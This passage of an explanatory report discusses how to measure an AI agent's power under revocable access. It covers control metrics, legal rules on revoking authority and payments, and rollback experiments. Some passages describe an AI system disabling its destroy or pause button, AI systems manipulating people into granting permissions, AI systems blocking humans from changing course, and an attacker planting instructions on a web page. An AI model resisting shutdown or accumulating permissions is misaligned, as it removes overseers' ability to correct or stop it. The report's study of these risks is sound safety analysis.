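An adviser that needs sign-off for every suggestion has $\phi = 0$, so it has no control mass, however many suggestions it makes. Shu and Wei treat the person, institution or AI system with the most control mass as the real centre of control.

Neither formula includes tenure. Control mass is a rate, so an agent with access for an hour has as much of it during that hour as an agent with the same permissions for a year. That suits the argument for irreversibility, but averaging causes a problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a day, each with a reach of 1. If 99 have an impact of 1 and one has an impact of 901, the average impact is 10.

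- If only the 99 small decisions are final, $\phi$ is 0.99 and the agent's control mass is 990.
- If only the large decision is final, $\phi$ is 0.01 and the agent's control mass is 10.

The agent with the final say on the large decision scores 99 times lower, although its final decisions have a total impact of 901, compared with 99 for the other agent. To avoid this, one would have to add up how much of each decision's impact is final.

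According to Shu and Wei's main result, the boundary stabilisation theorem, the control mass of every AI system stays below that of the human institution with the highest authority if three conditions hold. AI systems must have no authority to carry out decisions that are very hard to reverse. They must not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, computing clusters or privileged credentials. And they must not be able to expand their own permissions or capacity faster than a rate that outsiders set.

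The conclusion doesn't follow from the conditions, although they clearly restrict what an AI system may do. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 small decisions a day, each with an impact and reach of 1. All are easy to reverse, but 90% can take effect without review, so the system's control mass is 9,000. The company's board makes 10 final decisions a day with an impact of 100 each, for a control mass of 1,000. The AI system meets every condition and still has nine times as much control mass as the board.

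The proof is meant to show that the conditions cap the AI system's control mass, but it gives no minimum for the human institution's, so the AI system's could still be larger. Near the end, the proof also narrows its claim to "sovereignty-relevant" matters, where people must authorise irreversible actions and release critical resources. For those matters, the result mostly restates the assumptions. The third condition also has a gap, because a system that expands slowly but forever will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

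Nobody has measured these quantities either. Shu and Wei say their model needs to be calibrated for each sector, and suggest recording how many software deployments AI tools initiate and how often people override them. For now, control mass is more useful as a list of questions to ask about an agent than as a number. Its most useful component is $\phi$, because it focuses attention on the decisions that stand without anyone else's agreement.

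### An hour with $50,000 and a year with $2,000

Suppose agent A can send $50,000 irrevocably, but only during one hour. Agent B can redirect $2,000 between a company's accounts at any time for a year, and the company can always move the money back. A year has 8,760 hours, so a measure that multiplies the sum by the share of the year in which the agent can move it gives A a score of $50{,}000/8{,}760$, or 5.71.

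| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Send $50,000 irrevocably | Redirect $2,000 reversibly |
| Length of access | One hour | One year |
| Sum × share of the year | 5.71 | 2,000 |
| Largest loss left after revocation (dollars) | 50,000 | About 0 |

B has about 350 times as much power as A when power is weighted by time, but A has nearly all the power when it is measured by the loss that could remain after revocation.

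The time-weighted ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of period. If the company weights by share of a day instead, A scores 2,083 and B still scores 2,000, so their order reverses. A scores higher for any period shorter than 25 hours. It's hard to see why a measure of the agents' power should depend on whether the company uses days or years, since that choice changes nothing about either agent.

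B's score of about zero also needs defending, because it assumes that the company notices the transfers and can reverse them at little cost. If every day of B's access left some money unrecovered, perhaps through fees or missed payments, B's score would be well above zero and would grow the longer B had access. These losses would have to average $137 a day to match A's $50,000, which is a lot for an agent that moves $2,000.

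### Objections to counting irreversible actions

Taken literally, "irreversible" covers almost everything an agent does. Reading a file may leave a permanent entry in a log, and nobody can unsend a meeting reminder. A count of irreversible actions would therefore be useless, so the measure has to include how severe the effects are and how far they reach. Mohammadi gives each action a price based on the loss that remains over a set period after compensation, recovery and revocation. To be cautious, the price is a high percentile of the possible losses instead of the average. In the simulation, a company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the price is 52% of that value because one purchase in 20 loses at least that much.

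Checking these prices against a budget before each purchase kept the 50 agents within the company's limit in all 300 runs, but this works only if the prices are right. When the prices were half what they should have been, the agents exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the event that set off the buying also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, they exceeded it in 59%, because the prices were based on the usual recovery. Some losses, such as exposed data and damaged reputations, may not convert into money. Pricing answers the objection in principle, but it is hard to do.

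Reach is hard to assess because it can extend well beyond an agent's own permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent without access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, or may influence other agents that can do what it can't. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that highly capable systems might manipulate people into granting them more permissions. A list of what each agent can do alone would also miss the effect of the number of agents. In Mohammadi's simulation, individual spending limits were enough for 10 agents, but 1,000 agents under the same limits produced losses of 48 times what the company tolerates.

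A more serious objection is that long, reversible control can matter more than one lasting act. For example, an agent might set the heating in a care home all winter. The manager could override any setting but never does, and the residents are cold until spring. One could reply that the residents' cold days were irreversible even though each setting could be changed. That is true, but counting those days means adding them up over the whole time the agent had access, so the length of access still matters.

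This objection largely succeeds, but it doesn't justify the tenure discount, which also reduces the weight of payments and deletions that outlast an agent's access. The care home example shows only that the harm people suffer in the meantime should be added to the harm that remains, much as the formula for surviving power does in the supplier example. On that approach, agent A still scores $50,000, and B's score includes whatever it costs the company to have its money moved around for a year.

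Small reversible steps can also make access harder to revoke. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano describes people delegating work to billions of AI systems until the people have no alternative and the systems could stop them from changing course. Eventually, he says, people would not be able to roll the changes back. Shu and Wei describe a more ordinary case, in which a company redesigns its dashboards around a system's output, cuts staff and lets its procedures for exceptions fall out of use.

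The cost of taking work back from an agent can build up unnoticed. Suppose a company hands its agent one more procedure each month. Taking back a procedure costs $1,000, plus $1,000 for each later procedure that relies on it. If every new procedure relies on all the previous ones, taking back all $n$ procedures costs $1{,}000 \times n(n+1)/2$ dollars. After two years that is $300,000, although each of the 24 procedures would have cost only $1,000 to take back when the company handed it over.

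The reply is to assess the whole sequence, for instance by working out every few months what it would cost to remove the agent. Parkinson and colleagues use a similar idea in their leases. Apart from a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost of a lease depends on everything the agent has held so far in the session, so the agent can't get a dangerous combination more cheaply by requesting one part at a time. But here too the length of access matters in itself, since a company is unlikely to come to depend on an agent it uses for an hour.

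Finally, someone deciding which agent to worry about might reasonably care about risk rather than power. An agent with a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $50, while a less powerful agent with a 10% chance of losing $2,000 has an expected loss of $200. Most of the case for a tenure discount supports lowering the estimate of expected loss rather than the measure of power. Ending access after ten actions, correcting mistakes early and refusing to renew a badly behaved agent all make harm less likely, but they don't change what the agent could do in its first minute.

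It is better to estimate an agent's power separately from the probability that it will cause harm. A good safety record can justify a lower probability, but as *Artificial Id* argues, an agent's behaviour can change after it has its credential. If the record has also been used to lower the estimate of the agent's power, people may not notice how much depends on the agent continuing to behave safely.

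### Measuring what other people lose

Each of these measures starts from the agent. One could instead ask what options its principal, or anyone else, has lost by the time its access ends. One way to do this is to adapt relative reachability, the penalty on making states harder to reach, which Krakovna and colleagues (2018) set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The reachability of a state $s$ from the current state $\tilde{s}$ is

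$$R(\tilde{s};s) = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,N_\pi(\tilde{s};s)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(\tilde{s};s)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $\tilde{s}$ to $s$ by following a plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The penalty is the average drop in reachability over all states, compared with a baseline such as the agent having done nothing.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 30 steps away has a reachability of 0.74, and one that nobody can ever reach again has 0. The measure therefore counts slow repairs as partial losses rather than forcing a choice between reversible and irreversible. If $\gamma = 1$, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the chance of ever getting back.

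In the original method, $\pi$ is the agent's plan, but for revocable access it would have to be the principal's. The maximum assumes that the principal makes the best possible repair, so it overstates what a company with no tested backup procedure could recover. If the measure counts all states equally, it also ignores how much each one matters, as empowerment does.

Economists have a related idea, "quasi-option value", for decisions that people can't reverse. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) traces it to work by Arrow and Fisher in 1974 on developments that might do irreversible damage to the environment. The paper quotes a definition of quasi-option value as the difference in net benefits between the best decision and one that ignores what people could learn by waiting.

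Suppose a company could delete an old archive now and save $30,000 in storage costs, but there is a 20% chance that a lawsuit next year will make the archive worth $100,000. If the company must make a final decision now, deletion looks worthwhile, with an expected gain of $30,000 − $20,000 = $10,000 compared with keeping the archive forever. If it instead pays $5,000 to store the archive for another year, it will know about the lawsuit before deciding. It can then delete the archive in the 80% of cases where it turns out to be useless and save the remaining $25,000, for an expected gain of 80% × $25,000 = $20,000. The quasi-option value is the $10,000 difference between the two expected gains.

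An agent that deletes the archive during its one hour of access costs the company that $10,000, even if deletion was the better of the two options on the evidence available. A measure of the data lost could miss this, because the company also lost the chance to decide later. But quasi-option value is zero if there is nothing useful to learn by waiting. Sending $8,000 to the wrong supplier is a loss even then, so quasi-option value can supplement a measure of lasting effects but can't replace one.

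Expecting to learn more is not always a reason to be more cautious now. Claude Henry, another economist, wrote about an "irreversibility effect" in investment decisions, where the prospect of learning more favors caution. But *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences produces extra caution for every kind of information a person might receive. The archive example works because deletion destroys an option and waiting costs little. A company whose storage provider is about to raise its prices tenfold might do better to delete at once.

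Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure directly how many goals a person can achieve. Each goal is an event the person might want, and $V(g)$ is the probability that they could bring it about, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. Their power in bits is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

With $\zeta = 2$, the value used in the experiment, reliable options count for more than gambles. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in total, has 0 bits.

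A company that can choose any of the nine suppliers has $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, of power over the choice. If an agent signs a contract that the company can never leave, one outcome is certain and the others are impossible, so the company has 0 bits. If the company has an even chance of leaving and moving to any supplier it likes, the sum is $1 + 8 \times 0.25 = 3$, and it has 1.58 bits, exactly half the power it had before the contract.

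Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems try to increase human power, summed over people and over time. They choose the sum so that giving more options to someone who already has a choice can't make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. They expect a system with this objective to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, because waiting leaves the person able to decide for longer. In a simple version of their model where people make errors 10% of the time, the system would ask twice before obeying.

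A measure of human power can miss growth in the agent's power. Heitzig and Potham describe a system that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the system can understand. People gain power, so the metric shows no loss, but the system may gain more. Their objective could also work against revocation. They expect that a system with both a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. If it rated its own help highly enough, it might disable the pause button too.

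They have tested the objective only in a small grid world, where a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but they didn't test whether the robot would let someone switch it off.

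## Legal rules on contracts and payments made before authority ends

In the supplier example, the agent's power depended heavily on $q$, the chance that its last choice persists after its access ends. For contracts and payments, legal rules largely determine in advance whether a choice persists. Ending someone's authority generally stops them from making new commitments for the principal but leaves earlier commitments in place. The exceptions are narrow, and many depend on what the other party knew at the time.

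### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law covers people and organisations that act on behalf of others. US courts often rely on the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement isn't a statute, and state law can differ from it.

Under section 2.01, an agent has **actual authority** if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act that way. Suppose a company's buyer signs a supply contract at 9:20, and the company withdraws the buyer's authority at 10:00. The contract still binds the company because the buyer had actual authority at 9:20. To get out of it, the company needs the supplier's agreement, a cancellation clause or some other ground in contract law.

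Sections 3.06 to 3.10 set out how actual authority ends. It can end at an agreed time, much as a one-hour credential expires. It can also end when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. For example, an agent buying goods for a trade fair should stop if the organisers cancel the fair, even if nobody has told the agent to stop. A principal can also revoke authority at any time, even after promising not to, but the revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it.

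One exception is a power that someone gives as security. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell the borrower's shares if the loan goes unpaid. The borrower can't revoke that power unless the two have agreed otherwise.

Under section 2.03, **apparent authority** binds a principal if the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If the company had introduced its buyer to the supplier and never mentioned the dismissal, an order the buyer placed the next day could still bind the company.

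Other legal systems have similar rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still liable to a trader who had dealt with the agent before and didn't know about the change. Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, part of a collection of principles for international commerce, has a comparable rule for third parties who act reasonably and in good faith.

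### Software is not a legal agent

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger (2011), a US textbook on agency law, states that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it acts as an intermediary. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

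A company generally can't disown an AI agent's order by arguing that the software exceeded its authority, as it sometimes could with an employee. US law is more likely to treat the order as the company's own act. Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute for US states, attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comment gives the example of a computer that a person has programmed to order goods when stocks reach a certain level. The order counts as that person's, just as if an employee had typed it.

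The AI agent also has no legal duties. A human agent who ignores instructions breaches a duty to the principal, who may be able to recover the loss. A principal can't sue a program, so any claim has to be against a person or organisation, such as the vendor that built or ran it. That organisation can sometimes be a legal agent itself. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

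There is no settled rule on how revocation applies to software. A human agent's actual authority ends when they have notice of the revocation, but a program has no beliefs about what its principal wants, and disabling its credential is not obviously the same as notifying it. A court could apply the rules on apparent authority by analogy, or it could ask only whether the program's message was the company's act. The two approaches will often give the same answer.

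### Contracts that no person reviewed

A contract can be binding even if software negotiated and accepted it on both sides. Under section 14 of UETA, enacted in Maine as *§9414. Automated transaction*, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. "Electronic agent" is the Act's term for this kind of software and doesn't make it an agent in the Restatement's sense. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a post by the US law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA. The federal E-SIGN Act also covers electronic transactions.

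The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the UN commission that drafts model trade laws, takes a similar approach, but has no force until a state enacts it. Under article 5, nobody can deny a contract's validity solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. Article 7 attributes the system's actions to whoever uses it to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools without legal personality and starts from the principle that a business using one bears the risk of its output.

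Article 8, which is optional, softens this principle. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose an AI agent supposed to buy 100 pumps orders 100,000 for a company with ten employees. The supplier should probably have realised something was wrong. If the agent instead orders 1,000, and that seems plausible for the company, the supplier can probably enforce the order even if it surprises the company.

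Section 10 of UETA gives a separate right to undo errors, but it mostly protects people who deal with someone else's software. An individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 into an automated shop can undo the order if the shop gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must promptly report the error, follow the seller's reasonable instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. The shop can't remove this right by contract, but it can keep the right from arising by adding a confirmation screen.

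The company that uses the AI agent has no such right when the agent makes the mistake. The drafters' comment calls this a system error and says the ordinary law of mistake applies, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure. Suppose a company and its supplier agree to check every order against a purchase record, and a transmission error changes an order for 100 pumps to 1,000. If the company ran the check but the supplier skipped it, and the supplier's check would have caught the error, the company can avoid the altered order.

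Section 10 is also of little help once someone has received information. According to the comment, a person could return the information, but having had access to it counts as a benefit, so the transaction cannot be undone.

However, automated output isn't always binding. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of an Australian federal appeal court held that a computer-generated letter did not record a tax decision, because a decision required an authorised officer to reach a conclusion. The case concerned a public official's powers, so it offers little guidance on commercial contracts. An agent with the same technical access could therefore have different legal effects in a tax office and a purchasing department.

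A binding contract also isn't necessarily irreversible. US courts usually award money for a broken contract instead of ordering the losing party to perform it. If a company backs out of a $20,000 order for standard parts and the supplier can resell them for $18,000, leaving might cost about $2,000 plus expenses, so the contract is compensable. The effects are much harder to repair if a contract has already led the company to hand over a trade secret. An estimate of an agent's power should therefore use the cost of getting out of a contract and repairing its effects, which may be far less or far more than the contract's face value.

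### When a payment can be cancelled

The main US rules for bank wires are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, another model statute for the states, which mainly covers transfers between businesses. The version in Minnesota Statutes' *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* makes a bank's acceptance of the order the commit point. The sender can cancel if the bank receives notice in time to act on it before accepting the order. The notice must also pass any security check that the bank and sender use, unless the bank agrees to the cancellation anyway. A sender's bank normally accepts an order by carrying it out, so the sender may have very little time to cancel.

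After acceptance, cancellation requires the bank's agreement or a rule of the payment system that allows it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, there must also be a specific reason for cancelling. Either the original order was unauthorised, or the sender made one of three mistakes:

- it sent a duplicate of an earlier order;
- it ordered payment to someone who wasn't entitled to be paid; or
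- it ordered payment of more than the recipient was entitled to.

The $8,000 that the purchasing agent sent to the wrong supplier would probably count as a payment to someone not entitled to it. If the cancellation goes through, the recipient's bank can recover the money from the supplier as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. By default, the sender must cover the bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable legal fees, even if the cancellation fails. But if the agent had paid the right supplier the agreed price for parts the company didn't need, none of the grounds for cancellation would apply, and the company would have to ask the supplier for a refund.

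Card payments are often easier to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, for example because the goods never arrived, and the bank may recover the money from the merchant. The merchant can contest the dispute, which is unlikely to succeed if the cardholder just regrets the purchase. Instant payments are much harder to reverse. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, money reaches the recipient within seconds and the payment is final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to cooperate.

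Typically, no bank can cancel a blockchain transfer. Once the network has confirmed it, usually only whoever controls the receiving wallet can send the money back. A court can order that person to return it if the court can find them, and the issuers of some digital dollars can freeze the funds. The power of an agent that can send $8,000 could therefore differ considerably depending on which of these payment methods it uses, even if its credential lasts equally long in each case.

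### Consumers who give an AI agent access to their account

Regulation E covers consumer accounts in the US. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. But if the consumer gave someone the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them.

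The official comment gives the example of a family member or co-worker who makes transfers beyond what the consumer permitted. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers unless the consumer has already notified the bank. Taking the card back or telling the person to stop does not count as notice.

It is unsettled how this applies to an AI agent. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify. At least three readings are possible:

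1. The AI agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the transfer and it was not unauthorised.
2. The company that runs the AI agent is the person to whom the consumer gave access. The exception applies, and the consumer is liable until they notify the bank.
3. An attacker who tricked the AI agent made the transfer. The consumer never gave the attacker access, so the transfer was unauthorised.

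The third reading has some support in the official comment, which counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. But an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page may never obtain the consumer's code. It is also unclear whether the consumer has handed over an access device, because the regulation defines one as something "that may be used by the consumer" to start transfers, which might not include a token that only the software can use.

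The reading a court adopts could decide who pays. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can't hold a consumer liable for any part of an unauthorised transfer unless it has first given them certain disclosures, including whom to notify. On the first two readings, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised, so this protection doesn't apply. On the second reading, a consumer who revokes access only in the AI agent's settings could also remain liable for later transfers, because the bank hasn't been notified.

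### A morning's purchases

Suppose a company in Minnesota uses an AI agent to buy parts, and tells a supplier to treat messages from the agent's email address as coming from the company.

| Time | Event | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | **Grant.** The company lets the agent buy parts and make payments | No purchase yet, but the supplier can now rely on the agent's messages |
| 9:20 | **Signature.** The agent accepts a $20,000 contract, with $8,000 due at once | The contract |
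| 9:30 | **Payment.** The agent tells the company's bank to wire the $8,000 | The contract; the company can cancel the wire only if its bank has time to act before accepting it |
| 9:35 | The supplier's bank accepts the wire | The contract and the payment |
| 10:00 | **Revocation.** The company withdraws the agent's permission to buy and pay, but forgets its email account | The contract and the payment |
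| 10:10 | The agent emails an order for another $5,000 of parts, and the supplier accepts | Probably the new order as well |
| 10:30 | **Notice.** The company tells the supplier to ignore the agent's messages | Everything agreed before 10:30 |
| 10:40 | The agent emails a third order | Nothing new |

Only the order at 10:10 is uncertain. If a dismissed employee had sent it, the company would probably be bound through apparent authority, because it had told the supplier to trust that address and had not yet said otherwise. If software sent it, a court could reach the same result by treating the email as the company's own act. Even under UNCITRAL's optional article 8, the company would have to show that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected. That would be difficult if the order looked ordinary and came from the usual address.

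The agent had permission to buy for 60 minutes, but its messages could probably commit the company for 90. Measuring its tenure by that permission would miss the last 30 minutes. The company could have avoided this risk by closing the email account at 10:00, or by notifying the supplier before it withdrew the permission.

A tenure discount would be a mistake for the contract and the payment, because both stayed binding after 10:00. The discount makes more sense for orders the agent might have placed after 10:30, since revocation and notice together would have kept them from binding the company.

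### Proposals for revoking an AI agent's authority

Blycha and colleagues want to shorten the time between the revocation of an agent's authority and the other party's notice of it. Under their proposed system, a public or independent register would link every AI agent to a legally responsible person. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and the other party's software would check them before every transaction. Revoking the agent's authority would invalidate its credentials and those of any sub-agents it had created. The system would record when the authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, so that people could measure the delay.

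Businesses could also agree in advance that a revocation counts as notice from the time the register records it. In the Minnesota example, the supplier's software would refuse the 10:10 order if it had already received the revocation. But such an agreement works only for businesses that have joined. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that new legislation would have to settle whether the register gives notice to outsiders. An unregistered copy of the agent would hold no valid credential, but it could still deal with anyone who didn't check for one.

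Under their proposal, the document that revokes the agent's authority would also determine the legal status of its earlier acts. The underlying agreement could fix the damages in advance, which could put a limit on an uncertain loss. For instance, the supplier might have agreed that the company could leave any contract made in the past hour for a $500 fee. But such terms could bind only the parties that accepted them, and they would not by themselves recover money the supplier had already spent. Agreed periods for fixing a problem could also delay revocation, because the system would wait for them to expire before ending the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design, and they list testing it empirically as an open question.

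In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that account holders should be able to use certified AI agents on online platforms. A platform could still exclude uncertified or unsafe agents, but it couldn't refuse a certified one merely because it is automated. This would make the agent's access more secure against the platform, but the user would have to be able to end it at any time, and an agent that ignored revocation would lose its protection. Zhang and Xu support the proposal with an economic model and simulations that they describe as illustrative, so these are not evidence of how real platforms would respond.

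Legal rules determine who bears a loss, but moving a loss to someone else doesn't necessarily reverse it. If a bank refunds a consumer $500 for an unauthorised transfer, the consumer has lost nothing, but the bank is $500 short and the thief still has the money. The rules don't show how often AI agents make bad contracts, how often banks agree to cancel a wire, or how long companies take to notify their suppliers. They can indicate which transactions are likely to have a high $q$, but estimating $q$ requires evidence of what people manage to undo.

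## Experiments on undoing what an agent has done

Researchers rarely test whether anyone can undo what an agent has done. According to *Always-On Agents*, the benchmarks in which agents change databases and accounts check whether an action was correct, but not whether someone could trace and undo a wrong one. The survey finds that rollback is rare, especially for outside effects such as payments.

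The most direct evidence comes from Waghmare and Sufi, who ran small controlled tests on text files, a version-control system, a database and web browsers. They made the kind of change an agent might make, tried to undo it, and compared the result with the original. The tests grew out of a scale they had developed for rating agents' tools.

### Five classes of action

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
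|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask first, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
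| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without explicit approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets the three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore that state already exists, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. For a company's agent, that authority could come from the agent's own credentials.

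If a call has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines its class. Any call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. An operator can lower a private file edit to R1 by successfully saving the file before the edit goes ahead, but nobody can lower the class of a disclosure.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use similar categories. Their system scores each tool call from 0 to 1 before an agent makes it. A call with an exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensable call loses points for costs such as a cancellation fee, and a call with an external side effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so calls scoring 0.9, 0.85 and 0 score 0 together. The system refuses anything below 0.80. Kang and colleagues caution that identifying a way to undo a call doesn't prove that it would work. Their experiments don't settle this, because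 they measured how well agents did their tasks, not how often anyone recovered from a mistake.

### Why a deleted message is still irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, because deleting a message doesn't affect people who have already read it. For example, if an agent posts a company's confidential price list on a public forum and the company deletes the post four minutes later, anyone who read the list in that time can still use the prices.

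The classifier has to choose a class before the post goes out, when nobody can know who will see it, so its choice can't depend on whether anyone read the list in those four minutes.

The rule covers messages meant to reach outsiders, but if a change merely triggers a notification, such as moving a meeting, Waghmare and Sufi rate the change and ignore the notification. They accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Because the scale doesn't measure severity, the rule also puts a thank-you note in the same class as a leaked customer database.

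### Files that a colleague has edited since

In the file experiment, an agent's edit changed a private text file, and in some cases a colleague edited the file afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- **Whole snapshot**: put back the saved copy, whatever has happened since.
- **Guarded restore**: put back the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did.
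- **Three-way merge**: compare the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and remove only the agent's changes.

They tried each method in four situations with four versions of the file, for a total of 48 observations. In one situation no saved copy was available, so the agent's edit counted as R4 and didn't go ahead. The table shows the other three situations.

| Situation | Whole snapshot | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
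|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Every result was the same in all four versions, but this is weaker support than it seems because the versions differed only in their characters and line endings.

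Restoring the whole snapshot erased the colleague's work, but the file matched the original exactly, so a test that only compared the two would have counted this as a success. The chance of a clean repair therefore depends partly on what other people do after the agent has acted. A busy shared document could become hard to repair within minutes, while a file that nobody opens for a month stays restorable, regardless of how long the agent had access.

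### Git and a database

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git, which programmers use to record successive states of a project, and SQLite, a small database. They used two versions of each of 16 scenarios, and repeating the whole test gave the same results.

Git records each saved state as a commit, and the documented way to undo an agent's commit was a "soft reset". According to Git's documentation, this moves the branch back to an earlier commit without changing the working files or the changes staged for the next commit. The soft reset worked for ordinary commits, but when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches, the markers of a pending merge were missing after the reset in 2 of 2 cases. The files were all restored, but someone who continued from there could easily commit them without recording that they came from a merge. The draft label for this tool had been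 R1.

The undo did more damage if a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. Going back one commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. A guard that checked for later commits blocked the undo and preserved the colleague's commit.

The database had a similar problem. Dropping a table that an agent had created restored the earlier state if nobody had used the table. If someone had added a row in the meantime, dropping the table erased that row too, in 2 of 2 cases. One kind of table also left a small internal table behind when it was dropped, which is why Waghmare and Sufi class table creation as compensable rather than restorable.

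A rollback command could not undo updates to existing rows, because the tool committed each update before reporting back to the agent, which left no open transaction to cancel. The method that worked saved the old value in advance and wrote it back only if nobody had changed the row since. It also preserved a colleague's later changes to other rows.

### Closed browser tabs

In the browser experiment, Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to a half-written draft when an agent closes the tab. They tried two drafts in five kinds of editor, which differed mainly in how the page saved the text.

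| How the page saved the draft | Closed tab reopened, Chromium and Firefox | Closed tab reopened, Safari | Browser restarted, Chromium and Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Whole draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Temporary session storage | Whole draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Local save after every change | Whole draft | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Local save of the first edit only | Whole draft | First edit | First edit |
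| Rich-text editor, no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Not tested |

Closing a tab can therefore be restorable on one computer and destroy the draft on another, so a single label for "close tab" will sometimes be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi tested Safari through its normal desktop interface but ran the other two browsers without a visible window, so the differences may not come from the browsers themselves. An empty text box also doesn't prove that the draft is permanently lost, since a deletion first reported as permanent can turn out to be recoverable.

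### How much weight the labels can bear

The tools came from a draft registry that labels 536 tools, 115 of them as irreversible. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. The rating matched the draft label for 75 tools, was higher (harder to undo) for 67, and was lower for 6.

The reviewer, Sufi, disagreed most with the draft labels of R1, the label for exact restoration. Of the 31 tools with that draft label, Sufi left 1 in R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Of the 34 tools with a draft label of R4, 30 kept it.

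The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the tools the review consisted of approving batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. The match rate of about half doesn't show whether the draft labels or the new ratings are more accurate. But the direction of the changes fits the experiments, in which simple undo procedures often failed in more complicated circumstances.

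We can't estimate $q$, the chance that an agent's last choice persists, from these experiments. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery, and used synthetic drafts, files and databases on local machines. They also ran the colleague's edits one at a time, so the results don't cover someone changing a file during a repair. A result of "2 of 2" shows that a failure can happen under those conditions, but is weak evidence of how often it happens in a company.

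### Snapshots taken before an action

Some agent systems save the earlier state automatically. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that separates the process that proposes actions from an engine that checks them and carries them out. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a configuration, it saves a complete copy. The agent can't alter that copy, and the user can restore it with a command.

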